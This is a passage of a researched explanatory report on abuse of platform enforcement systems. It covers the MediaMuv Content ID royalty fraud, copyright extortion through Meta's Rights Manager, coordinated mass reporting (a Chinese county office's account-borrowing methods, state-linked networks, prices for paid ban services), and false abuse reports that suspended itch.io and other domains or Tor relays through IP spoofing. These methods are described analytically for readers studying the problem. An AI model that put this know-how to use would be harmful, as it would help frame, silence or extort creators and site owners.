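In 2016 Batista noticed that nobody was collecting the advertising revenue from many songs online. He uploaded copies to YouTube, claimed to own them and began to receive royalties. Early the next year he and Jose Teran founded a company, MediaMuv, to do the same with far more music. In February 2017 Batista emailed YouTube under another person's name, said that MediaMuv owned over 50,000 songs and asked for access to YouTube's system for managing rights. The two men also hired an intermediary to administer their claims. In July one of them forged three contracts with companies that supposedly managed artists, and the two men sent the contracts to YouTube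 and the intermediary. MediaMuv also sent some emails under the names of employees who didn't exist.

Batista's admissions refer to a contract between MediaMuv and YouTube. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports instead that the company wasn't a direct member of Content ID and relied on the intermediary's access. In either case, the checks on who could make claims failed to stop MediaMuv, which owned none of the works it claimed.

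MediaMuv at one point had five to eight people looking for songs that weren't yet earning anything, according to the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). When one man complained that the company was taking his royalties, Teran answered that it had contracts and that "we can keep discussing this in front of a federal judge, thanks".

The $23.46 million averages about $100 per song per year across 50,000 songs and nearly five years. A musician who had never earned anything from a song on YouTube was unlikely to notice that amount going to somebody else, and most of the victims lived outside the United States. The dispute process was also of little use to them because only the uploader can dispute a claim, and in many cases the uploader may have been a fan with no rights in the song and no good reason to object. YouTube therefore probably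 counts most of MediaMuv's false claims as undisputed.

Phoenix New Times' *Federal Indictment Alleges “YouTube Thieves” Scammed Music Artists* recounts that MediaMuv was claiming video game soundtracks by 2019, and that one YouTube user published a video to warn fans of the game *Doki Doki Literature Club* about the claims. Investigators interviewed Teran in October 2019. YouTube was still paying royalties when a grand jury indicted the two men in November 2021. Twelve days after Teran received the summons, another $285,344 arrived, and he moved $191,450 of it into a new bank account.

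Both men pleaded guilty. Teran received 70 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023). Batista received 46 months and forfeited two properties, two cars and about $1 million in bank balances (US District Court for the District of Arizona, *Judgment in a Criminal Case*, 2023). About 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered the men to pay them $3.37 million, or 14% of what the fraud had brought in.

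MediaMuv wanted money, so it had reason to leave the videos online. Someone who wanted to silence a rival could use the same kind of access to block the rival's videos.

### Extortion with Meta's Rights Manager

Rights Manager, Meta's equivalent of Content ID, looks for matching material on Facebook and Instagram. Its users can monitor or block what it finds. Meta decides who may use it, as YouTube does with Content ID.

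In 2024 Bloomberg reported that extortionists in the Middle East were using Meta's copyright tool against people with large followings, including activists, models and business owners. Candid.Technology's *Middle Eastern influencers targeted by copyright extortion schemes* summarises the report. The attackers filed a false copyright complaint about a victim's posts, waited for Meta to act, then asked the victim on WhatsApp for money to withdraw the complaint. Some sold monthly or yearly subscriptions that promised protection from further complaints.

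Accounts with access to Rights Manager sold for up to $3,000, and many had reportedly been hacked. Some freelancers charge only €20 for a false DMCA notice, but a buyer can use an account repeatedly. If each ransom were $300, for example, ten would cover the highest price. Local organisations that work with Meta could help victims, but this sometimes took weeks, and an influencer losing income every day may prefer to pay. Awas al-Saadi, who founded one of these organisations, the Iraqi non-profit Tech4Peace, estimated that extortionists had made as much as $1 million, though this is a guess that no court has tested.

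Attackers have allegedly backdated Facebook posts to support false copyright claims. Bar and Bench's *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright* reported in July 2026 on suits in the Delhi High Court by Pushkar Raj Thakur, who teaches about finance, and Neeraj Joshi, another online creator. They allege that attackers replaced the contents of old Facebook posts with newly copied videos and kept the original dates, so the copies appeared older than the creators' own videos. The attackers then allegedly used the copies to claim ownership through Rights Manager. Thakur says he lost access to dozens of videos. He is seeking about 20 million rupees in damages from Meta and the alleged attackers.

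This resembles the backdated articles that people have used in DMCA notices. But these posts were on Meta's own service rather than a forger's news site, so Meta presumably has a record of when somebody edited them, which ought to help the victim. The creators contend that Meta's automated system acted without properly examining that history.

The court had not ruled on the alleged flaw when these reports appeared. Meta promised not to remove Thakur's videos over copyright strikes before the next hearing and agreed to restore the deleted ones once he supplied their web addresses. In Joshi's case, the court ordered Meta to hand over account details and connection records that might identify the attackers. More complaints followed, and by 9 September Meta had restored two videos by the comedian Pulkit Mani, according to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Issues Summons On Stand-Up Comedian Pulkit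 Mani's Suit* (2026). Restoring a video suggests that Meta found the copyright claim against it weak, but doesn't show how the claimant made the claim.

### Restricted access as a safeguard

YouTube says it limits Content ID to a small group because its public web form attracts abuse and a false reference file does far more damage than a false request. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it, compared with 295,531 who used the web form.

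The evidence that restricting access reduces attempted abuse is fairly good. In the second half of 2023, YouTube classed 6.17% of web form requests as abusive. The rate was 0.96% for the Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of a user's videos but leaves the user to request their removal, and 0.00% for a version of the web form reserved for approved businesses. Part of the difference must come from who receives access, since YouTube chooses people who have a record of valid requests and who also have something to lose. These rates cover only removal requests, so they would not have included MediaMuv's claims, and YouTube publishes no comparable rate for false ownership claims in Content ID.

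Even a large reduction in attempts may not be enough. YouTube says a web form request affects one video or a handful, while a single invalid reference file can affect thousands. If a false file affects 1,000 videos and a false request affects one, false files have to be 1,000 times rarer to affect the same number of videos in total. If they were only ten times rarer, the restricted tool would still affect 100 times as many. This comparison leaves out the severity of the harm, which is usually greater for a removal than for a revenue claim.

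The average active Content ID user made about 562,000 claims in 2025, while the average web form user obtained about nine removals. The biggest labels and studios greatly raise the Content ID average, so an attacker who captured a typical account would have less power than that average user, but still much more than someone using the web form.

False claims are easier to reverse when many of them come from one reference file or one user. When YouTube removes a bad reference file, it releases every claim that came from it, so nobody has to dispute them one by one. It can also withdraw a user's access to the matching system. Both remedies depend on YouTube discovering the fraud, and MediaMuv collected royalties for nearly five years.

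Restricting access to matching tools can also keep out the victims of false claims. Bar and Bench's *Why are scammers getting Meta's copyright protection tool but not creators* reported in August 2026 on a hearing in which the business coach Mohit Kumar alleged that scammers had registered his videos in Meta's Rights Manager and used them to bring strikes against his accounts. He had applied for the tool three times, and his lawyer said that Meta had rejected him each time without a clear reason. The judge compared this to "giving the key to the robber and not to the owner". Meta said that it had reversed the strikes and restored the videos, and that it would consider Kumar's application once it had verified his claims.

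## Mass reporting to get accounts banned

Few people have access to Content ID, but anyone with a social media account can flag a post. In mass reporting, a group coordinates many flags against one target to get its posts removed or its account banned. Attackers can do this without a stolen song or a backdated article. They hope the number of complaints will make the target look guilty, or at least bring it before a moderator or program that might make a mistake.

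### From flags to a ban

Users who flag a post or account usually pick a reason from a menu, such as spam or impersonation. The flag joins a queue, where a program, a moderator or both decide whether the post or account breaks a rule. Platforms publish little about how they order the queue. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the number of flags can matter. Some platforms hide a heavily flagged post until a moderator reviews it, and the moderator may also treat the number of flags as evidence against the post. Hiding a post can do harm even if a moderator later restores it, for example if it advertises a protest that is over by then.

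Each removal can add a strike to the account. Under Meta's policy page *Disabling accounts* (updated July 2025), a user may face further 30-day bans on posting or lose the account after five strikes, depending on how serious and frequent the violations are. Han (2021), in *Advancing our approach to user safety*, describes a TikTok system that starts with a warning, moves on to suspensions of a day or two, or up to a week of view-only access, and ends with a permanent ban. Old violations eventually expire, so an attacker who wants a ban has to get several posts removed fairly close together.

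Some accusations skip these stages. Meta tries to disable accounts that misrepresent their owner's identity as soon as it learns of them, and it may ban an account for a single post of child sexual abuse material. An attacker who convinces Meta that a real person's account belongs to an impostor can therefore get it disabled even if it has no strikes.

### What the companies say about numbers

Instagram tells its users that the number of reports doesn't determine whether it removes something. Han wrote that mass reporting on TikTok doesn't cause automatic removal or make removal by the safety team more likely. TikTok (2026) repeated in April that it acts on violations, not on the number of reports, and said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. That percentage doesn't include wrongful removals that nobody appealed or that TikTok failed to correct.

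These statements are about the outcome of a review. Flags could still trigger reviews that would not otherwise have happened, and that can be enough to get an account banned. Suppose Ida has 200 posts about knitting on Instagram, none of which breaks a rule, and Rolf arranges for one flag against each. The reviewers ignore the number of flags, but they wrongly remove 2% of the innocent posts they check, so Ida can expect to lose four. If the mistakes are independent and each removal counts as a strike, she has a 37% chance of reaching five strikes. If Rolf had flagged only 50 posts, her chance would have been about 0.3%. Flagging four times as many posts therefore makes five strikes more than 100 times as likely, even though the reviewers ignore the number of flags.

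Large-scale data, though old, give the companies' position some support. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) examined 10 million abuse reports from Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked each flagged post before deleting it. People who posted more also collected more flags. Yahoo clearly wasn't banning people by counting flags, since only about half of the 1% of users with the most flags lost their accounts, and 40% of the suspended users had never received a flag.

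The same researchers concluded that users were generally not abusing the flagging system, because the number of flags a person received correlated closely with the number that inspectors upheld. But a campaign that fooled the inspectors would have counted as honest reporting, and a few hundred victims among 1.5 million users might not have noticeably changed the correlation.

### A county internet office in China

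Zhang, Xu and Liu (2024), in *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, studied mass reporting from the attackers' side. In the summer of 2022 they spent three months in a county-level internet office in a prosperous city in eastern China, observing its daily work and interviewing 42 current and former staff. The office had seven formal employees, whose job was to monitor more than 60 social media platforms, find criticism of a district with over half a million residents, and get it removed before it spread.

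China's national internet regulator has direct leverage over the platforms, but a county office can't order them to delete anything. The director had contacts at the big companies and saved them for emergencies. For everything else, the staff used the report button on their own phones, like any other user. A private company's monitoring software picked out suspicious posts, and the staff decided which to report. Many of the posts they reported were trivial, such as ones mocking the new mayor's taste in clothes or videos of teenagers smoking at school.

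At first the reports often failed. Platforms had little reason to delete harmless posts that entertained their users, and they gave less weight to accounts that repeatedly sent unfounded reports. They apparently didn't know that these accounts belonged to officials. Opening new accounts didn't help, because the platforms could use phone numbers and device records to tell when one person was running several.

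The office borrowed other people's accounts instead. Staff welcomed the researchers warmly, and an experienced officer soon explained that they wanted the visitors' phones because the social media accounts on them had no history of heavy reporting. Staff also recruited friends and relatives. The office circulated a spreadsheet of usernames and passwords so that staff could report from a colleague's account without asking when that colleague was off work.

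When it needed more reports, it used a chat group of nearly 100 people, nicknamed the Cavalry Team. Most were civil servants on loan from other departments, who received no extra pay and stayed on call in the evenings and at weekends. When someone posted a target in the chat, the members reported it together within a short time. One officer told the researchers that it made no difference which reason for reporting they selected, because a company facing a burst of reports would skip the review and delete the post. The officer was inferring this from experience, since neither the staff nor the researchers could see inside the platforms' systems.

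One weekly summary lists 301 targeted posts, of which 286 (95%) came down. The researchers considered this success rate typical of what they observed, and they estimate that targeting these posts took several thousand individual reports. If that means 3,000 to 9,000, each post drew an average of only 10 to 30 reports.

The flags probably achieved less than the 95% suggests. The office compiled the tally itself, for superiors who wanted to see results, although members did have to save a screenshot of the platform's reply after each removal. No one tracked a comparison group of similar posts that the team didn't flag, and some of the 286 might have disappeared anyway because the people who posted them changed their minds or the platform's own censors found them. Chinese platforms also have political reasons to delete awkward posts, and foreign platforms might not. The study attributes the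 method's success partly to the office's connections with the platforms, which is hard to reconcile with its account of staff passing as ordinary users.

The figures come from one office and one week, and they are for posts, not accounts. A group that could get 95% of the posts it chose removed could presumably push many accounts past a five-strike limit, but the researchers didn't study bans.

Mass reporting also had little effect on a story that was already spreading, so it suited small targets that few people would miss. A scandal at a local hospital produced 5,226 critical messages within 24 hours, and more than 20 newspapers followed it up. An officer said nothing could be done at that speed.

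The platforms' policy of giving less weight to frequent reporters made the attack harder. Seven employees could no longer manage it alone, so the office needed the spare time of about 100 people and their families' accounts. A government department can get that help for free, but Rolf would have to pay for it or persuade a lot of friends.

### Networks on Facebook and Instagram

No tally like the Chinese one exists for other countries, where most of the evidence consists of attackers' boasts and Meta's announcements. On 31 August 2020 Facebook suspended a network run from Pakistan, including 453 Facebook accounts, 107 Instagram accounts and groups with 1.1 million members. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* found that the network had urged people to report critics of Islam, critics of Pakistan's government and army, and members of the Ahmadi religious minority. Members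 of the network used a browser extension that automated the reports.

The network claimed more than 200 successes. The Stanford researchers couldn't confirm that the reports had caused the removals. Some of the accounts had deliberately insulting fake names, which clearly broke Facebook's identity rules, so a single honest report might have been enough to remove each one.

*The Insta-mafia* (Kayser-Bril, 2021), an investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, followed two groups. One operated from Pakistan and also distributed a browser extension for mass reporting. Its lists named about 400 targets in forty countries, including Ahmadis, atheists, feminists and journalists. The overlap with the Stanford case suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. If it was the same extension, it remained in use after Facebook's suspensions.

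The other group was a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who could report an Instagram user hundreds of times with a few clicks. They wanted accounts to sell. One 16-year-old said that after Facebook suspended an account, he persuaded the company that the account was his and took it over.

Emma, a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers, had already recovered her account several times after false reports. Kayser-Bril saw her username in the group's chat and contacted her. Two days after they spoke, her account disappeared. This is better evidence than a boast because the attackers named her beforehand, but it is a single case. Facebook wouldn't answer detailed questions on the record, but said it had invested significantly in technology to detect coordinated or automated reporting.

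Government supporters have also used mass reporting. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, announced the removal of a Vietnamese network that had sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual critics of the government. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government* adds that many of the operators set up fake accounts in their targets' names, then reported the real accounts as fakes. The activist Nguyen Van Dai told Radio Free Asia that attackers had got his account suspended five times in 2021, for about a month each time.

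A few months later, Meta removed about 200 accounts run from Russia that had falsely reported people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for hate speech, bullying and other violations. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report*, the operators chose their targets in a Facebook group of about 50 members that was ostensibly about cooking. Their reporting increased in mid-February 2022, just before the invasion of Ukraine. Some targets drew thousands of complaints, so with only about 200 accounts, the operators must have reported the same people repeatedly from the same accounts. Platforms can detect such repetition fairly easily, and Meta's automated systems had already disabled many of the accounts.

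Meta has also accused people linked to Bolivia's government of combining fake accounts with mass reporting of the opposition, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). Meta does not say in any of these announcements how many posts or accounts it wrongly removed because of the reports, a number that only Meta could easily find out.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has no chapter on mass reporting, which could mean that the problem has shrunk or only that Meta has other priorities. The report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to store until they looked established. Meta treats these as fraud, but they might also be useful for mass reporting, since the Chinese office kept running out of old accounts with no record of false reports.

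### Why targets can't tell what happened

For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed social media creators who had experienced mass reporting. Creators have to stay visible to earn a living, which also makes them easy to find and attack. The interviews indicate that an attack leaves them with few sources of help and can restrict their access to the platform's support.

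In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of people who flag content, one participant described friends and colleagues who had lost their accounts after hostile users all reported them on false grounds such as spam. Yet some participants believed that flagging rarely gets anything removed. Both impressions may be accurate, because one person's flag against an abusive post can sit in a queue while a burst of false ones gets a quick response.

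Interviews like these are good evidence of how a ban affects someone but weaker evidence of what caused it, because the target normally doesn't learn how many flags arrived or who sent them. Mahmud, an atheist in Belfast whom Kayser-Bril interviewed, was on the Pakistani group's list and had lost hundreds of posts over seven years, but he couldn't tell whether that group had ever attacked him.

Accounts can be banned suddenly for reasons other than mass reporting. When Instagram suspended an account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, Meta's engineers blamed an AI tool whose "reading" activity had set off a security system, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Without that explanation, mass reporting by political opponents would have been a reasonable guess. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation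 is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automated moderation also deletes accounts by mistake.

This uncertainty makes disputes hard to settle. Sugebo (2026) reports in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* that Adonay Berhane, an Ethiopian with 5.4 million TikTok followers, lost many videos over a wave of alleged violations in March 2026. He and other Ethiopian creators blamed mass reporting, and some believed that people were selling it as a service. Sugebo acknowledges that the claims need verification. TikTok replied that the article offered no concrete evidence of such services "beyond a few anecdotal opinions". That criticism of the Ethiopian evidence is fair, but sellers in other countries have advertised openly.

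### The market for bans

Pearson reported for Reuters that some accounts in the Vietnamese network offered takedowns for sale in their profiles. In China the trade is called "account striking". Sixth Tone's *Scammers Are Targeting China’s Content Creators for Ransoms* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Beijing News, which found sellers on second-hand trading sites and reported that the practice had spread that summer. For comparison, the table also gives a ransom demanded over false copyright claims on Instagram, reported in The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026).

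| What the buyer or victim pays for | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 500 complaints to a Chinese platform | 25 yuan (about $3.70) | Sixth Tone |
| 5,000 complaints to a Chinese platform | 60 yuan (about $9) | Sixth Tone |
| Licence for a mass-reporting browser extension | $10 | Kayser-Bril |
| An Instagram account seized after a suspension | $20 to $50 | Kayser-Bril |
| Withdrawal of false copyright claims on Instagram | From $50 | The News International |
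| Withdrawal of complaints against a Chinese creator | 1,000 yuan (about $150) | Sixth Tone |

At the bulk rate of 60 yuan for 5,000, a complaint costs about a fifth of a US cent. The price of a ban can't be calculated from this, because the platform may ignore the accounts that file the complaints. But an extortionist who bought 5,000 complaints and collected one ransom of 1,000 yuan would get back nearly 17 times what they spent.

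The victim who paid that ransom was a 19-year-old who posts videos of herself painting. After the same person reported two of her accounts, she lost one, which had nearly 60,000 followers, and many videos from the other, which had 260,000. Once she paid, the attacker withdrew the complaints and the videos came back. This sequence is fairly strong evidence, which the Stanford researchers never had, that the complaints caused the removals.

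The vlogger Jia Bojun lost eight videos in under an hour because of complaints that they infringed other people's rights to their own image, although nobody else appeared in them. Anyone who watched the videos would have seen this, so it seems likely that they were removed without anyone checking them. A cybersecurity expert who works with several Chinese video platforms said that AI moderation tends to remove first and review later.

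Some sellers boast of making more than 50,000 yuan a month. That would take 50 ransoms of 1,000 yuan, or more than 800 sales of the 5,000-complaint package. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, especially those who also charge apprentices to learn the trade.

### The Dog Book lawsuit

In November 2026, a company that sells photo books of dog breeds as The Dog Book sued in federal court in Florida, accusing a rival publisher, Remus Collection, of hiring someone to get The Dog Book's accounts banned. Van der Sar, who describes the complaint in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* for TorrentFreak, believes this is the first US case against a seller of account-banning services. No court has tested the claims, and the defendants have not yet appeared.

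The complaint alleges that the attack began with ordinary reports. Remus accused The Dog Book of copyright infringement in August. One of Remus's principals and others then asked their Instagram followers to report the company for fraud, and on 7 September Instagram suspended its account. The next day, Remus's lawyer agreed that Remus would stop calling its rival a fraud. A day later, The Dog Book's replacement account went down too. Some of the followers who reported the company may have believed the accusation. If so, they were mistaken, and only the organisers were framing anyone.

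In early October Meta received six copyright notices against pictures and videos of dogs posted by The Dog Book. All six named The Dog Book itself as the owner. Meta acted on them, though it should have looked odd that a company appeared to be demanding the removal of its own advertising. Checking who owned the pictures would not have exposed the alleged fraud, because the notices named the company that had posted them.

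A man then contacted The Dog Book and said he was responsible for the notices. He wrote that a client was paying him $1,000 to get the company banned from Facebook and Instagram. He proposed that The Dog Book take its pages offline for 30 hours so that he could pass this off as a ban and collect his fee. In return, he would withdraw the strikes and reveal who had hired him. The company tried it one weekend but brought its pages back too early, and he complained that he hadn't received his money. When The Dog Book asked whether his clients were Remus and its principals, he said yes, but by his own account he was already deceiving whoever had hired him.

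The complaint says the campaign has continued. In recent weeks somebody has reported the company's Facebook accounts, which show dogs and books about dogs, more than 400 times for sexually explicit content.

The Dog Book puts its losses at more than $600,000. Dividing that by the alleged $1,000 fee gives a loss-to-cost ratio of at least 600, six times the ratio in Ida's original case. Both numbers are doubtful. The claimed loss equals the full price of 5,000 books, and it presumably includes the September suspensions, which came before the hired man appeared and may have required the organisers only to write to their followers. If a tenth of the loss came from his work, the ratio would be 60. The fee also depended on a permanent ban, which he apparently hadn't delivered. He needed his victim to switch the accounts off for him, which suggests he couldn't reliably get them banned.

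## False abuse reports that suspend domains and servers

A business that loses its Instagram account can still sell through its own website. But the website depends on several companies that its visitors never deal with, and any of them may act on an abuse report.

### Who can switch off a website

Ida rents space for her knitting-pattern shop on a hosting company's server. She bought the shop's domain name from a registrar, which had it added to the master list for its ending, such as .com, which a registry maintains. When customers type the name, their browsers use the domain name system (DNS) to find the server's numerical address. Separately, blocklist operators publish lists of domains and addresses they consider harmful, and other companies decide what to do with the lists.

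| Company | What it can switch off | What Ida would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | A page, a server or a customer's whole account | Whatever she keeps there, perhaps including her backups |
| Registrar | The domain name | Every page and email address under the name |
| Registry | The domain name | The same, and her registrar can't reverse it |
| Blocklist operator | Nothing directly | Visitors and email, wherever other companies use the list |

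A registrar suspends a domain by giving it a status called clientHold, and a registry does the same with serverHold. CyberInsider's *Telegram’s t.me domain suspended at the registry level, breaking links worldwide* explains that the registry takes the name out of the DNS, so it no longer leads to the servers behind it, even though they are still running. Mail systems also use the DNS to find where to deliver messages, so email to the domain stops too. If Ida gave her registrar an address at her own domain, she won't receive its message explaining the suspension.

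In July 2026 the .me registry suspended t.me, the domain that the messaging service Telegram uses for short links, over a single page. The US Treasury had sanctioned First VPN Service, which sold anonymous internet connections to ransomware gangs, and had included a t.me page in its list of the company's web addresses. The suspension broke links for as many as a billion people. Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram’s short-link domain* (2026) reports that Identity Digital, which runs the registry's technical systems, confirmed that the Treasury had requested the block. TechRadar's *US sanctions on rogue VPN accidentally break Telegram's short links worldwide* reports that the links worked again about 19 hours later, after Telegram had removed the company's channels.

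The sanctions were genuine, so nobody was framing Telegram. But a registry can only disable a whole domain name, not a single page. Telegram's registrar, GoDaddy, couldn't lift the suspension, according to The CyberSec Guru's *t.me serverHold Status Explained*. Murphy (2026) noted in *Cybercrime link as t.me gets taken down* that the Treasury hadn't listed the same channel's address on Telegram's older domain, telegram.me, which kept working throughout.

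In a comment on a Domain Name Wire article, Jothan Frakes, who works in the domain industry, compared suspending a domain over one abuse complaint to cutting off a county's electricity because a neighbour is playing loud music. He thought complaints should go first to the hosting company, which can usually deal with the particular page or service.

Some registries suspend domains without a complaint. According to *Abuse investigation by registries*, a help page from the registrar Openprovider, registries check domains against public blocklists and sometimes suspend them without informing the registrar. Radix, which runs domain endings such as .online and .site, also suspends domains that look suspicious before anyone has used them for abuse. Its criteria include brand names in the domain, registration patterns and similarities to earlier registrations. An owner who thinks Radix has made a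 mistake can ask it to reconsider.

### ICANN's duty to act

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) sets the contracts that registrars must sign to sell domains under generic endings such as .com. Since 5 April 2024, these contracts have required registrars and registries to act on well-evidenced DNS abuse. ICANN's *New Report* (2024) limits the term to malware, botnets (networks of hijacked machines), phishing (imitating a trusted organisation to steal information), pharming (diverting people to fake sites), and spam used to deliver any of these. The term doesn't cover ordinary trademark or copyright disputes.

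ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) sets out two separate duties in the registrar's contract. Section 3.18.1 requires the registrar to take reasonable and prompt steps to investigate and respond to abuse reports. Section 3.18.2 requires a registrar with "actionable evidence" of DNS abuse to promptly take whatever action is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. The contract doesn't always require a suspension. For example, the registrar can get the customer to remove the harmful material.

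People who think a registrar has ignored them can complain to ICANN. ICANN (2026) reports closing an average of 1,168 abuse complaints a month between July 2025 and June 2026. It closed 97% of them as invalid and sent 3% to registrars. May 2026, when ICANN closed more than 6,000 complaints, raises the average, but the invalid share is still 95% without that month.

ICANN doesn't investigate whether a reported domain is really being used for phishing, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how many abuse reports are false. ICANN closed 86% of the phishing complaints it judged invalid or unactionable between June 2025 and May 2026 either because the domain was already suspended or because the complainant hadn't shown that they had reported it to the registrar or registry first (ICANN, 2026).

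Few cases passed this screening. ICANN resolved 202 phishing cases with registrars over the same 12 months. The registrar had suspended the domain in 136 (67%). In another 44 (22%), it didn't have actionable evidence of abuse, so even after careful screening these complaints didn't justify a suspension on the evidence available. Some of those 44 domains may still have hosted phishing, since a phishing page can disappear before anyone checks it or be shown only to certain visitors.

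In its tables, ICANN counts suspension as an appropriate response and has no entry for wrongful suspensions. Owners can complain to ICANN about suspensions separately, but in February 2026 it received only 20 complaints about domain suspension, compared with 912 about abuse. Wrongful suspensions may be rare, or their victims may not know that ICANN takes complaints.

A registrar that acts too slowly on abuse reports can lose its accreditation. According to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*, ICANN sent the Estonian registrar Trustname four breach notices in 78 days and then ended its accreditation. One notice concerned domains that imitated banks and a tax agency. Trustname had suspended them only after ICANN contacted it, several weeks after receiving detailed reports. ICANN demanded, among other things, that Trustname justify notifying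 the domains' owners and giving them time to respond. Giving that time to someone running a fake bank site is hard to defend, but the same delay would protect an innocent owner from a false report.

Webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) describes a proposal to make registrars investigate a customer's other domains after an abuse complaint about one of them. Criminals often register domains in batches, so this would probably catch more malicious domains. The proposal is at an early stage and calls for investigation, not automatic suspension. But a false report about one of a customer's five domains could lead the registrar to investigate all five and wrongly suspend any of them.

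### itch.io

In December 2024, a report about one page took down itch.io, a large marketplace for independent video games. The report came from BrandShield, whose software searches the internet for misuse of its clients' brands. The page concerned *Funko Fusion*, a video game from one of those clients, the toy company Funko.

Leaf Corcoran, itch.io's founder, gave the fullest account in Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024). Five or six days before the outage, he received reports of "fraud and phishing" through his hosting company, Linode, and his registrar, iwantmyname. He removed the reported page, disabled its creator's account, and told both companies. Linode confirmed this and closed the case, but the registrar didn't reply.

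On the night of 8 December, Corcoran got an alert that the site was down and found its domain was on serverHold. He emailed the registrar's abuse and support addresses, got no answer, and turned to social media. The site was back the next morning.

The companies disagree about who was responsible:

| | What they said about the page | Whom they blamed for the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Funko | It imitated the *Funko Fusion* development website | Not itself: it never asked for all of itch.io to come down |
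| BrandShield | Its software had identified abuse | The service providers, since it had reported one address |
| Corcoran | It was a fan's page with screenshots and links to the official site | Mainly BrandShield, for alleging fraud, but also the registrar |

Corcoran guessed that nobody at the registrar had closed the ticket and that an automated system disabled the domain after a set number of days. PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* quotes itch.io suggesting the same. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and neither news report includes the registrar's own explanation. Registries normally set serverHold, so the registrar may have passed the complaint to the registry rather than suspending the domain itself.

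Corcoran called BrandShield "the malicious actor" because he thought it had alleged fraud to get faster action than a copyright notice would bring. The label matters because the page's author could have answered a copyright notice with a counter-notice, whereas a phishing report calls for urgent action. But no published evidence shows that BrandShield knew the page was harmless or wanted to take down the marketplace. The evidence is consistent with a careless report, followed by a failure to notice that Corcoran had already dealt with it. The contractual duty on DNS abuse didn't cover this domain, because .io belongs to a British territory and isn't one of ICANN's generic domains, although a registrar may use one procedure for everything it sells.

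### An old redirect and a copied home page

The electronics news site CNX Software lost its domain in 2022 because of a real phishing link. Its owner, Jean-Luc Aufranc, had used an advertising service that sent readers to shops through a subdomain, go.cnx-software.com. He stopped using the service the year before but left the subdomain in place. Someone used the subdomain in a link that led to a phishing page on another company's server, and the link was reported.

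In CNX Software's *How to get your domain suspended in five easy steps!* (2022), Aufranc recounts finding his site down on 28 March. He had bought the domain through a reseller, so every question went through the reseller to the registrar and back. After 26 hours he received a screenshot that cut off the offending address. The domain came back on 29 March, although he hadn't fixed anything, then went down again on the 31st. He saw the full evidence on 1 April and removed the subdomain, and his site returned the next day. It had been offline for roughly three days.

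The registrar may have tried to warn him, but its records still held an old email address that nobody read. The reseller's support staff promised to send him details by email at the domain they had just suspended. He couldn't move the domain to another registrar because the suspension locked it.

Aufranc considered whether an enemy had made the report, but thought it more likely that an infected computer had created the link. Either way, the report was accurate about the link but misleading about him. The registrar could have asked him to remove the subdomain, which would have disabled the link without affecting 12 years of articles. He advised other owners to fix the problem immediately instead of arguing, even before they know all the details. That is sensible for someone who needs a site back, but an owner who follows this advice may give up something lawful because of a false report.

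Andrew Allemann of Domain Name Wire had a similar experience with his hosting company, Vultr, in February 2020. Somebody had sent an email containing a copy of his home page's code, including links to his site, and the recipient complained of spam. Vultr shut down all of his websites and his wife's, including her podcast feed. He couldn't move them elsewhere because he kept the backups with Vultr as well. Michele Neylon, whose company also has hosting customers, commented under Allemann's article that it would never take down a site over a single complaint and would usually try to contact the customer first.

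Frakes wrote in the same discussion that people misuse abuse reports to disrupt competitors, but he didn't name any cases. As with mass reporting, malice is hard to prove when the target doesn't know who sent the report. The best-documented deliberate attack of this kind targeted servers and left traces that the servers' owners could examine.

### The attack on Tor

Tor hides its users' identities by sending their encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteers' servers, called relays. Exit relays connect to ordinary websites on the users' behalf, so they often attract complaints about what users do. Non-exit relays only carry traffic within Tor and rarely need to connect to machines outside it. A small group of servers, the directory authorities, keeps the list of available relays.

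According to the Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), Tor's directory authorities began to receive complaints on 20 October 2024 that they were scanning other people's networks. Complaints about non-exit relays followed. One reached Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who writes as delroth (2024), at 1:03 am on 29 October. His host, Hetzner, had forwarded it from the security company WatchDog Cyber Defense. It listed 25 attempts in just over 70 minutes to connect to port 22, which is normally used to log in to servers remotely. Such attempts are a common sign that malware has taken over a machine.

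Bourdon's server had not sent any of them. Somebody was using IP spoofing, which means sending packets with someone else's address as the source. The internet delivers a packet by its destination address, and the source address is whatever the sender wrote, like the return address on an envelope.

Normally, to open a connection, one machine sends a request, the other answers, and the first confirms. In this attack, the attacker sent a request to a stranger's machine with a Tor relay's address as the source. The stranger's security system recorded an unwanted connection attempt from the relay and, on some networks, automatically sent a complaint to the relay's hosting provider. The stranger's machine also sent its answer to the relay, which had made no request. Such answers are called backscatter.

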